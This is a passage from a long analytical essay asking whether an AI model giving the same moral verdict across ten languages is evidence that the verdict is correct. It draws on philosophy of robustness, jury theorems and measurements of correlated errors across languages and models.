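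Calling the verdict on the daughter "independent" is incomplete without saying what it is independent of. The test supports the claim that the verdict is independent of which of these ten languages the tester used. If five models from different developers also gave the same verdict, it would also be independent of which of those models the tester used.

Reutlinger adds a second requirement, that nobody has evidence undermining the result. In his example, a scientist learns that a colleague has replicated her experiment, then learns that the colleague used a method known to be highly unreliable. She should now be less confident, because the replication looks like luck. Similarly, a supervisor who learns that raters rewarded lenient answers to family questions should put less weight on the ten matching verdicts, even though the verdicts haven't changed.

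### Which explanations agreement rules out

Scientists often trust a result more after finding it by several methods, a practice that philosophers call robustness analysis. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that a new method justifies more trust if it can rule out an explanation of the result that the earlier methods left open.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. The grains' unusual shape might have explained the motion, so Brown tried pollen from other plants and saw the same thing. A vital force in living matter might also have explained it, so he tried powdered minerals, and those moved too. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that movements within the liquid caused the motion.

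Brown could not have ruled out the vital force just by testing more kinds of pollen, because all pollen comes from living things. Similarly, asking a model about the daughter in an eleventh language cannot show that its answer is correct.

Schupbach states the condition in terms of probability. Let H be the explanation a scientist favours, H′ a rival, E the results so far and Rₙ the same result found in a new way. The new test separates the two explanations when

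P(Rₙ | H and E) ≈ 1 and P(Rₙ | H′ and E) ≈ 0.

The scientist should expect the result if hypothesis H is true and expect not to find it if the rival hypothesis H′ is true. If the result appears, it rules out H′. This supports H more if H′ was plausible at the start and fitted the earlier results well.

Suppose the model has cleared the daughter in English by answering "no". One explanation, H, is that it judges such cases well. Another, H′, is that a phrase in the English text caused the answer. If H′ is true, the answer will probably change in Swahili, so a Swahili "no" is evidence against H′. A third explanation is that preference training made the model lenient about families in every language. If that is true, a tester should expect "no" in Swahili just as firmly as if H is true, so answers in Swahili or any other language can't separate these two explanations.

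The table applies the same reasoning to several possible causes of the model's "no".

| Possible cause | Expected answer in other languages | Does agreement count against it? | A change that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the English version | Often different | Yes | Another language, or a rewording |
| Opinions in English text that affect only English answers | Often different | Yes | Another language |
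| Opinions in English text that affect answers in every language | The same | No | A model trained on different text |
| Preference training that rewarded leniency | The same | No | The same model before preference training |
| The developer's guidelines on family matters | The same | No | A model with different guidelines |
| The tester's sympathetic description of the daughter | The same | No | A rewritten case |

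None of these causes implies that the daughter did wrong. A supervisor could accept that preference training produced all ten answers and still think she was blameless. Schupbach's account covers such rival explanations, which could be true alongside the favoured one. They compete with it because once someone accepts either explanation, the evidence gives no further reason to accept the other. A supervisor who accepts the training explanation therefore can't cite the ten answers as support for their opinion of the daughter.

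The test can still be useful even though the ten answers share a source. Schupbach rejects the common idea that different ways of finding a result must be independent of one another. Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals shared most features, including the water, but they were still good evidence against the vital force. A shared feature is a problem only when it could plausibly have caused the result. Training text and preference training could plausibly cause a moral verdict, so they are problems here.

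Results can agree because a shared feature of the method produced them. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. Later experiments showed that whether the structures appeared depended on how researchers prepared the sample, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. If every laboratory had kept preparing samples the same way, their images would all have kept showing mesosomes.

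Philosophers disagree about how much robustness proves, especially for results from models. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the dispute. In Schupbach's account, Kuorikoski and colleagues hold that economists guard against error when they get the same result from models with different simplifying assumptions, because the result then doesn't depend on any one false assumption. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova reply that such agreement can suggest hypotheses but can't justify them. Even on Kuorikoski and colleagues' more optimistic view, agreement protects only against errors in the assumptions that the researchers varied.

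### What agreement does certify

Suppose the translations are faithful and the right answer is the same in every language. If the model answers "no" in all ten languages, the answers are either all right or all wrong. The test rules out a language-specific error in this case, but the model could still be wrong in all of them.

Agreement lets a supervisor who reads only English know the Tamil verdict from the English one. If a court later settles a legal question that the model answered the same way in all ten languages, the ruling shows whether every answer was correct. The developer would still have to repeat the test after correcting a mistake, because a correction made in English might not carry over to Tamil.

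Agreement also makes it harder for users to get the verdict they want by switching languages. If a model condemns an act in English and permits it in Portuguese, a bilingual user can ask in Portuguese and quote the answer to everyone else.

Equal treatment is probably the most important thing agreement certifies. Suppose a court uses a model to advise on bail, and two suspects have identical records, one in English and the other in Spanish. The model recommends jail for both. If that is wrong, both have a serious complaint, but neither can say they would have gone free if their file had been in the other language.

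People generally care about this separately from whether the decision is right. The faulty scale would wrongly exclude two boxers who are each one kilo under the weight limit, but it wouldn't give either of them an advantage over the other. Science has a similar norm. Reutlinger quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1942 that whether scientists accept a claim must not depend on the nationality, race, religion or class of the person making it. A person's language seems just as irrelevant to whether they deserve bail.

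But equal treatment has limits. If a model is right in English and wrong in Swahili, its developer could achieve perfect agreement by making the English answers wrong as well. That would harm English speakers without helping Swahili speakers. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It suggests that developers shouldn't pursue agreement at the expense of accuracy, though it doesn't show that equal treatment is worthless.

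A model can also give the same verdict in two languages while properly considering only one asker's situation. Suppose it clears the daughter because it assumes that a care home is an ordinary choice for a family. If the other asker lives where almost nobody uses care homes, the model reaches the same "no" without properly understanding what the daughter's decision meant to her father and neighbours.

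### Objectivity as invariance

In *Invariances* (2001), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a view that seems to make agreement much more important. He wrote, as Reutlinger quotes him, that "an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations". Something is invariant if it stays the same when other things change.

Nozick took the idea largely from physics. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different distances and times between the same two events, but they all agree on a particular combination of distance and time, which physicists treat as more fundamental. Temperature is a simpler example, since a warm room is equally warm whether we measure it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. If translation is like switching between temperature scales, a verdict that stays the same in ten languages looks like an objective fact.

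However, the test checks only whether the model's answer stays the same, so it shows at most an objective fact about the model, that it clears the daughter in all ten languages. If a thermometer reads three degrees too high, converting the reading from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not correct the error. Nozick's definition also requires invariance under all admissible transformations. Replacing the model, its training text or its raters seems as admissible as replacing the language, and the test does none of these.

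One problem with the definition is that almost anything is invariant under some change. Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2002, pointed out that his thoughts could stay the same while he walked around a room, which hardly makes his mind objective and the position of his body subjective. Reutlinger notes that his political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, which doesn't make them objective either. Because the choice of change matters so much, Reutlinger's own definition specifies which things have to vary.

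Nozick also gave an account of objective belief, which McGinn thought much sounder. On this account, a belief is objective if the process that produced it was free of biases that pull beliefs away from the truth. A supervisor wants to know something close to this about the model. Comparing its answers in ten languages can reveal a bias that differs between languages, but not one that affects them all equally.

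In ethics, Nozick had a different kind of invariance in mind. His example, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, is the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. The rule tests whether a judgment holds when people swap places. A tester could apply this by replacing the daughter with a son, or by asking the daughter to imagine herself as the ageing parent. Even then, according to the University of Vermont lecture notes *Nozick on the genealogy of ethics*, Nozick claimed only strong parallels between ethics and factual matters, not that ethics is definitely objective.

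### Coherence as justification

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Laurence BonJour developed an influential version of this theory in 1985. Someone might argue on these grounds that ten matching verdicts justify one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's criteria for a coherent set of beliefs, which are consistency, many strong inferential connections and few unexplained anomalies. Ten translations of "she did no wrong" are consistent, but they state one belief ten times. A better test of coherence would check whether the verdict fits the general principles the model gives when asked and its verdicts on related cases, such as a son who made the same choice or a daughter who refused to pay for any care.

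Critics of coherentism object that even a large set of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no connection to the world. Two equally coherent sets could also contradict each other, as the two models with opposite verdicts on the daughter do on a small scale. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs drawn fairly directly from experience. BonJour never claimed that coherence was enough by itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes. The cross-lingual test has nothing that corresponds to experience unless the tester adds cases with known answers.

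Coherentists often compare agreeing beliefs to agreeing witnesses. In an example from *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, a crime has ten suspects, and we have as much reason to think the witnesses are liars as truth-tellers. Every witness names Smith without colluding. This seems to be strong evidence against him, because liars working separately would probably have named different people.

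Philosophers including Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have proved theorems that limit this argument. Poston (2021) explains in *Coherence & Confirmation* that people take the theorems to show that agreement between reports adds nothing unless each report already gives the claim some support. He argues that the theorems matter less for theories of knowledge than many philosophers suppose.

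A supervisor doesn't need to settle that dispute. Each of the model's answers may well carry some weight, so the test might meet the theorems' requirement. But the witness example is persuasive because the witnesses gave their accounts separately, and the model's answers aren't separate in that way. The supervisor is more like a detective who has taken ten statements from one witness, each through a different interpreter.

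### Reflective equilibrium and agreement between people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way of justifying moral views called reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Norman Daniels later argued for including wider theories in the comparison, such as theories about human nature or the role of morality in society.

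Agreement across languages is one requirement of reflective equilibrium, since someone who condemns the daughter in Spanish and clears her in English hasn't reached it. But the method works by testing judgments against principles and theories that might conflict with them, and a translation of the same verdict gives the person no new reason to revise anything. Critics such as Richard Brandt have also complained that people who follow the method may only rearrange the prejudices they started with. That worry applies strongly to a model whose training made it too lenient, because its principles could be too lenient as well.

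Some theories go further and treat the right kind of agreement as part of what makes an act right, rather than only as evidence that it is. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds roughly that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and rational discussion.

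Scanlon and Habermas have in mind agreement between people with different interests. In the daughter's case, these people include her father, who may have wanted to live with her, and any brothers or sisters who would have to help. Each of them could object to a proposed principle. The model's Arabic answer doesn't represent Arabic speakers in this way, and the model has nothing at stake in any of the ten languages. The answers could represent ten communities only if each one matched what speakers of that language would accept. That is doubtful, because Vicario and colleagues found that a model's differences between languages didn't preserve the differences between countries.

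Habermas insists on real discussion because he doesn't trust one person to work out alone what everyone else could accept. A single model answering in ten languages is still working that out alone. Scanlon's theory, by contrast, allows one person to think through what others could reasonably reject, and a model might do that well. If it did, its verdict would deserve trust because it had properly weighed the father's and the daughter's reasons. A supervisor could learn more about that weighing by reading one full answer than by seeing that ten verdicts agree.

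### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

Michael Smith observes in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral argument tends to bring people's views closer together. He takes this as some reason to believe that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things, which his theory requires for moral facts to exist.

This kind of convergence happens when people start with different views and change their minds because of the arguments they hear. The model's ten answers come from the same weights, with no exchange of arguments. Even among people, convergence can have other causes, such as conquest, trade or a common religion. By Schupbach's reasoning, convergence supports the existence of moral facts only to the extent that we can rule out those causes.

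Some people now make a similar argument about agreement between different AI models. If several models refuse to approve of enslaving an imaginary species, even when the story removes every selfish reason for refusing, then the models may have worked out through reasoning alone that slavery is wrong. Agreement between models is better evidence than one model's agreement across ten languages, because the models have different weights.

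But the models' developers probably trained them on overlapping text, much of which condemns slavery, and then on ratings from people who also condemn it. Telling a model to set aside its ethical views doesn't change its weights. The tester's questions could also produce the agreement. If every model first has to explain what the creatures feel and what it would mean to override their interests, most of the moral argument is already in the prompt.

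Researchers could test some of these explanations by using models that haven't had preference training, or by removing the leading questions. The most informative case would be one where good reasoning supports a different answer from the most common opinion in the training text. To choose such a case, though, a researcher would already need to know which answer good reasoning supports.

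## How much agreement is worth when the answers share a source

Ten matching mistakes would be very unlikely if the system judged the daughter's case separately in each of the ten languages, but a single mistake would produce them if all ten answers repeat one verdict. Probability theory can quantify the difference, and even a small chance of a shared verdict makes the agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

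### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual reason for trusting many matching opinions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes that a jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct, and that each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. If jurors are right less than half the time, the reverse holds and larger juries do worse.

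Unanimity is much stronger evidence than a bare majority. Ten independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in about 2.8% of cases and all wrong in about six cases in a million. Both outcomes are rare, but the first is about 4,800 times as likely as the second, so a unanimous verdict from these jurors is right 99.98% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for n independent advisers who are each right with probability p:

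chance that a unanimous verdict is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes meet the theorem's independence condition just because no voter influenced another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but if all the jurors heard the same convincing liar, they will tend to be wrong together. Opening a fresh conversation for each language likewise keeps the Swahili answer from affecting the Korean one, but the same weights produce both.

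### Allowing for a shared verdict

A simple calculation can allow for a shared source. With probability s, the system gives one shared verdict in all n languages. Otherwise, it judges the case independently in each language. Either way, any single verdict is right with probability p, and the supervisor can't tell whether the verdicts are shared or independent.

If p = 0.7 and s = 0.1, and the AI model judges 10,000 cases in each of ten languages, the languages share a verdict in 1,000 cases. Those are all unanimous, 700 rightly and 300 wrongly. In the other 9,000, the model judges separately in each language, and the answers seldom all agree. They are unanimously right in about 254 cases and unanimously wrong in less than one. Of the roughly 1,254 unanimous cases in total, about 954, or 76.1%, are right.

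The same count for any values of s, p and n gives

chance that a unanimous verdict is right = [sp + (1 − s)pⁿ] ÷ [sp + (1 − s)pⁿ + s(1 − p) + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The numerator adds the probabilities of the two ways the answers can be unanimously right, through a shared verdict or through n separate ones. The denominator also includes the probabilities of the two ways they can be unanimously wrong. When s is 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent advisers. When s is 1, it gives p, because copies of one verdict provide no more evidence than the verdict itself.

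The table gives the results for p = 0.7.

| Chance of a shared verdict (s) | 2 languages agree | 3 languages agree | 5 languages agree | 10 languages agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 84.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 82.2% | 87.5% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| 0.9 | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 70.1% |

In the care home case, suppose the supervisor thinks the AI model judges such families correctly seven times in ten. After the English answer alone, they should be 70% confident that the daughter did nothing wrong. If the supervisor knew that the other nine answers were separate judgments, their agreement would raise this to 99.98%. If there is an even chance that all ten answers repeat one verdict, the other nine raise the 70% by less than one percentage point.

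Raising s, the chance of a shared verdict, from 0 to even 1% increases the risk that ten unanimous answers are wrong from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 13. Shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that when nine such models agreed about how two sentences were related, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time.

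### Why more languages can lower confidence

In every row of the table except the first, confidence eventually falls as more languages agree. With s = 0.5, it is 75.3% for two languages, 76.1% for three and 70.8% for ten.

This happens because matching answers are evidence both that the verdict is right and that the languages share it. The supervisor starts out thinking a shared verdict is as likely as not. Separate judgments would often differ, so each further match makes a shared verdict more likely. Its probability is 63% after two matching answers, 73% after three and 97% after ten. By then the supervisor has almost certainly heard a single opinion, which is right 70% of the time.

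Testing more than three languages will often lower a supervisor's confidence, but that isn't a reason to stop at three, because the new figure will be more accurate. A supervisor who stops there is 76.1% confident only because they don't know what the other seven languages would say. There is a 75% chance that all seven would agree, which would lower their confidence to 70.8%. There is a 25% chance that at least one would disagree, which would raise their average confidence in the first three answers to about 92%, because a disagreement shows that the languages are judging separately. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is 76.1%.

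### Unanimous witnesses

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same pattern in police line-ups. From earlier experiments with eyewitnesses, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. They set the chance of guilt at 50% before any witness speaks.

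With these figures, the probability of guilt rises with each of the first three unanimous witnesses, then falls, and never reaches 95%. After ten witnesses it is about 59%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues link this to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. On the line-up figures, the probability of guilt would be barely above chance if 23 witnesses all agreed, so the rule makes some statistical sense. Gunn and colleagues add that their curves for the court are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because real judges talk to one another.

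Unlike the witnesses who shared a verdict in the earlier calculation, witnesses at a biased line-up respond to the bias and not to the suspect's guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards 50%, where it stood before anyone spoke. If preference training had made a model so lenient that it cleared every child who paid for a care home, its ten answers would likewise give the supervisor no reason to change their earlier opinion of the daughter.

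People seem to handle this kind of evidence badly. In *Too Good to Be True*, a 2026 experiment by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, too many signals pointing the same way could be a sign that they were misleading. Participants performed poorly overall, and groups did little better than individuals.

### When the shared source has its own accuracy

The formula assumes that a shared verdict is right as often as a separate one. There is no particular reason why it should be. The text and ratings that push all ten answers the same way could be better than the model's separate judgments or worse. So let a shared verdict be right with its own probability q, while separate verdicts are still right with probability p:

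chance that a unanimous verdict is right = [sq + (1 − s)pⁿ] ÷ [sq + (1 − s)pⁿ + s(1 − q) + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = 0.7, s = 0.5 and ten languages, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 90.3% if q is 0.9, 70.8% if q is 0.7 and 41.6% if q is 0.4. These figures are close to q because ten separate judgments would almost never all agree, so nearly all unanimous verdicts are shared ones, which are right with probability q. The supervisor ends up about as confident as they already were in the shared source. When s is small, it takes more languages for confidence to come this close to q. With s = 0.1 and q = 0.4, confidence after ten matching answers is still 52.2%.

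Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar result for juries. Jurors see the same evidence, so they don't have separate access to the truth. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Depending on how much certainty the law demands, even an unlimited number of jurors might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

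A supervisor can't learn q by counting how often the answers match. In the example above, all ten languages agree in 51.4% of cases both when q is 0.9 and when it is 0.4, because a shared verdict produces ten matching answers whether it is right or wrong.

It is hard to tell from the agreement rate alone how often the answers share a source. If all ten languages agree on 90% of cases, the model may be giving one shared verdict in those cases and be right 70% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is about 70% reliable. But the languages would also all agree on about 90% of cases if the model judged independently in each one and was right 99% of the time, and then a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be right.

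The remaining 10% of cases help to distinguish these. Very accurate separate judgments would nearly always split nine to one, while 70% accurate ones would often split seven to three or six to four. Sasahara and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, its members are probably not independent. But languages that were each wrong 99% of the time would also nearly always split nine to one when they split, so distinguishing them from accurate languages requires cases with known answers.

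### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them changes the results in different ways.

This calculation allows only two verdicts, so any two wrong answers must match. If the system could also answer "it depends", separate mistakes might differ, and a match would be better evidence. With three verdicts, and wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong ones, two matching answers are right 77.5% of the time when p = 0.7 and s = 0.5, up from 75.3% with two verdicts. When ten languages agree, the figure is 70.8% with either two or three verdicts, because a shared mistake is the same in every language however many verdicts there are.

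How often models make the same mistake depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that a panel of different models almost never all gave the same wrong answer to competition maths problems, but did so on 14% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

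The formula also uses one value of s for every case. If s varies from case to case but accuracy doesn't, the average s gives the right overall result, but it misleads about particular kinds of case when shared verdicts are concentrated in some of them. A model might repeat one verdict across languages on family duty, where preference training was heavy, but judge boundary disputes between neighbours separately in each language. Ten matching answers would then deserve less trust for the daughter than for the neighbours.

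Some languages may also share more with one another than with the rest. If seven of the ten always repeat one another and the other three judge separately, ten matching answers amount to four separate opinions, which are right 96.7% of the time when p = 0.7. That is much stronger evidence than one opinion but much weaker than ten. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that when mistakes are concentrated in a smaller group of a panel of AI judges, majority decisions can become less reliable even while the panel's average error correlation falls. A tester therefore needs to know which languages fail together as well as how often they do.

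Equal accuracy in every language is probably the least realistic assumption, since models have seen far more text in some languages than in others. If a model is right 90% of the time in English and 55% in Swahili, and judges separately in each, a matching Swahili answer raises confidence only from 90% to 91.7%. A match from a language in which the model does no better than a coin toss adds nothing, and a match from one in which it is usually wrong should lower confidence. These differences don't matter when the model uses one shared verdict, because it then gives the same answer in strong and weak languages.

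Accuracy also varies between cases. Suppose that half the cases are easy, and each language gets 95% of them right, while the other half are misleading, and each language gets only 45% right. The average is still 70%. If the languages judge separately, ten matching answers are right more than 99% of the time overall, because nearly all unanimous cases are easy ones. But if the supervisor has reason to think that the daughter's case is one of the misleading ones, the chance that ten matching answers are right is only about 12%. This can happen without a shared verdict, because the case itself misleads each language separately.

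Finally, the formula treats sharing as all or nothing, so in the formula a single dissenting answer proves that the languages judged separately. With p = 0.7, the majority verdict would then be 99.9% likely to be right after a nine-to-one split and 96.7% likely after a seven-to-three split, while ten matching answers would be only 70.8% likely to be right when s = 0.5. Few supervisors would accept that, and rightly, because a language might depart from the shared verdict by accident, perhaps through a mistranslated clause. If each language does so 5% of the time, the majority verdict after a nine-to-one split is 78.3% likely to be right, only slightly better than the 71.4% for ten matching answers.

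Condorcet's optimism also fails under looser kinds of dependence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses committees in which a common factor makes members tend to err on the same cases without forcing every vote to match. Some chance of error remains however large such a committee is.

### When the accuracies are themselves in dispute

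For a question about French maintenance law, a tester could estimate p and q from cases that courts have decided. But people who disagree about the daughter's moral case will also disagree about how often the model judges such cases correctly. Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a ground truth and warn that treating a contested question as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from users.

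The arithmetic is still useful to people who disagree, because each of them can put in their own figures. Two supervisors might both take p to be 0.7 and s to be 0.5. The first admires the developer's preference training and thinks a shared verdict is right 90% of the time. The second thinks the training made the model too lenient about families and puts the figure at 40%. After the English "no", the first should be 80% confident that the daughter did nothing wrong, and the second 55%. After ten matching answers, the first should be 90.3% confident and the second 41.6%, which means the second now thinks the daughter probably did do wrong. The gap between the supervisors has grown from 25 points to about 49.

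Neither supervisor has made a mistake in reasoning. Both take the ten answers mainly as evidence that the verdict is shared, but they disagree about what a shared verdict is worth. Adding an eleventh language would push them slightly further apart, so a supervisor who wants to persuade the other has to argue about the model's training or produce cases whose answers they both accept as known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems don't require moral facts to exist independently of people. They need only a standard of correctness fixed before the vote, so p and q can have meaning even for people who doubt that moral verdicts can be correct. These probabilities could measure, for example, how often the model's verdicts match what the father's neighbours would conclude on reflection, or what the supervisor would decide after a week's thought.

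The choice of standard can then change the result even when the answers stay the same. The same ten "no" answers might come from a source that matches one community's judgments 90% of the time and another's 40% of the time. If a supervisor reports that ten languages agreed but doesn't name the standard, readers can't work out how much confidence the agreement deserves.

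## How often a model's languages make the same mistakes

The supervisor in the care home case can only guess how often the answers in the ten languages repeat one shared verdict. Researchers can estimate this using questions whose answers they know. They count how often a model gives the same answer in two languages, then compare that with the count expected from independent judgments of the same accuracy.

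### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

If a model is usually right in two languages, its answers in them will usually match, even if it makes its mistakes separately in each. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that allows for this. They used it to compare different models, but it works equally well for one model asked in two languages:

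score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two answers match. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match if the mistakes in one language had nothing to do with the mistakes in the other. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with C options,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (C − 1)

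The first term is the chance that both answers are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and the same, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the answers match as often as independent judgments would, and a score of 1 means they always match.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both English and Swahili on four-option questions, and gives the same answer in both on 90% of them. If its mistakes in the two languages were independent, expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or 65.3%, so the score is (0.900 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. The model can be right in both languages on at most 80% of the questions, so it gives the same wrong answer twice on at least 10%, compared with 1.3% if its mistakes were independent. If the model were 95% accurate in each language, 90% agreement would score slightly below zero, because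 independent answers would match about 90.3% of the time.

The score also estimates how often the languages share a single verdict instead of judging separately. If they share one with probability s and otherwise judge separately, with the same accuracy either way, observed agreement is s + (1 − s) × expected agreement, and the score equals s. At a score of 0.71, ten matching verdicts would give little more evidence than one.

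Among earlier measures, Cohen's kappa doesn't account for accuracy, and the one Goel and colleagues built on, from Geirhos and colleagues in 2020, counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues also use the probability a model gives each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as completely disagreeing. A tester who sees only the answers can leave the probabilities out.

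Two answerers can score above zero without ever giving the same wrong answer. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) has an example in which two answerers get the same five of six questions right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. With three options per question, the score is 0.43 by Goel and colleagues' formula. The paper prints 0.45 because it leaves out the formula's second term. Missing the same question is some evidence that the two answerers are not independent.

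The formula uses a₁ and a₂, the model's accuracy in each language, so testers can calculate the score only for cases with known answers. For the daughter's case, a supervisor has to use a score calculated from exam questions, but the languages may share more mistakes about family duty than about chemistry.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for accuracy differently. It tests whether a new method makes a model more consistent by sorting pairs of answers into those where both, one or neither is right, then comparing consistency within each group. The pairs with two wrong answers are the informative ones, because two right answers to a factual question nearly always match and a right answer doesn't match a wrong one. This comparison also requires an answer key.

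### The same model or another model

Mishra and colleagues applied the score to eight small open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 13,844 multiple-choice questions on 47 subjects in each of 20 languages, from English and Spanish to Amharic and Telugu.

For all eight models, one model's answers in two languages tended to be more alike than two models' answers in the same language (p < 0.001). This held when Mishra and colleagues compared each model only with the closest-sized model from the other family, and when they looked only at pairs that included English. So a supervisor who has an English answer from one of these models would probably get a more independent second opinion by asking another model in English than by asking the same model in Swahili.

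The resemblance between languages was stronger in larger and more accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.79 for both size and accuracy, though this trend comes from only eight models. Mishra and colleagues suggest that larger models may have seen more text in low-resource languages, but they couldn't check this because the developers haven't released the training data. If the trend extends to much larger models, agreement between their languages will be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

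Languages resembled one another more in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences. Mishra and colleagues had expected this because questions of ethics and sociology depend more on culture. Their humanities questions include two sets on moral disputes and moral scenarios, so the finding applies to normative judgment, but only on questions that had been given a fixed answer.

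If the model judges moral questions separately in each language, a lower score means the languages share less, so their agreement on those questions is stronger evidence. But the score would also fall if translation garbled more of the humanities questions, or if the model followed one shared view and occasionally slipped in a weaker language. In those cases, the answers that still matched would mostly come from the shared view and would be no better as evidence than before.

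### How much the languages follow English

English may be one reason a model's answers match across languages. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, used GPT-4o to translate 12 English benchmarks into 61 languages and counted how often each model's answers matched. In most cases, the other languages matched English more often than they matched one another. On a test of factual recall, GPT-4o's answers in two languages matched 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for English and another language.

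Han and colleagues see this as a sign of English's central role. But they count raw matches, and models are usually more accurate in English, which by itself raises the number of matches. The scores in the table come from applying Goel and colleagues' formula to Han and colleagues' published averages for two tests. ARC-Easy is a set of simple school science questions, and in MultiNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores are rough because they are based on the assumption that every language other than English has the average accuracy.

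| Model and test | Average accuracy | Any two languages match | Score | English and another language match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-Easy | 93.6% | 90.3% | 0.21 | 94.3% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, MultiNLI | 69.8% | 74.6% | 0.46 | 79.3% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MultiNLI | 42.5% | 42.0% | 0.11 | 44.8% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, MultiNLI | 32.7% | 86.2% | 0.79 | 92.6% | 0.89 |

For GPT-4o, English still leads slightly after the correction, by 0.04 on ARC-Easy and 0.03 on MultiNLI, but the scores are too rough to show whether differences this small are real. The evidence is stronger on the factual recall test, where the gap in matches is larger than the gap in accuracy. On facts, the model's answers in other languages may therefore really be following its English answers.

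GPT-4o's answers matched across languages more often on ARC-Easy's science questions than on MultiNLI, but its score on ARC-Easy was less than half as high. This is because most of the ARC-Easy matches were correct answers. A supervisor who saw only the raw counts would conclude that the languages had more in common on ARC-Easy, although the scores suggest the opposite.

The smallest Gemma model was right about a third of the time on MultiNLI, a test with three options. That is no better than guessing, yet its answers in any two languages matched 86% of the time, probably because it gave the same label to nearly every question. The next larger model was right more often, but its answers matched across languages less than half as often. Without an answer key, a tester who chose between the two models by agreement would pick the worse one.

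Related languages matched especially often, even after Han and colleagues divided by accuracy. Croatian and Serbian were an extreme case, and the Romance, Slavic and Germanic families showed the same pattern. A tester who asks about the daughter in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French will therefore probably learn less than one who asks in Spanish, Swahili, Korean and Tamil, provided the model is competent in all of them.

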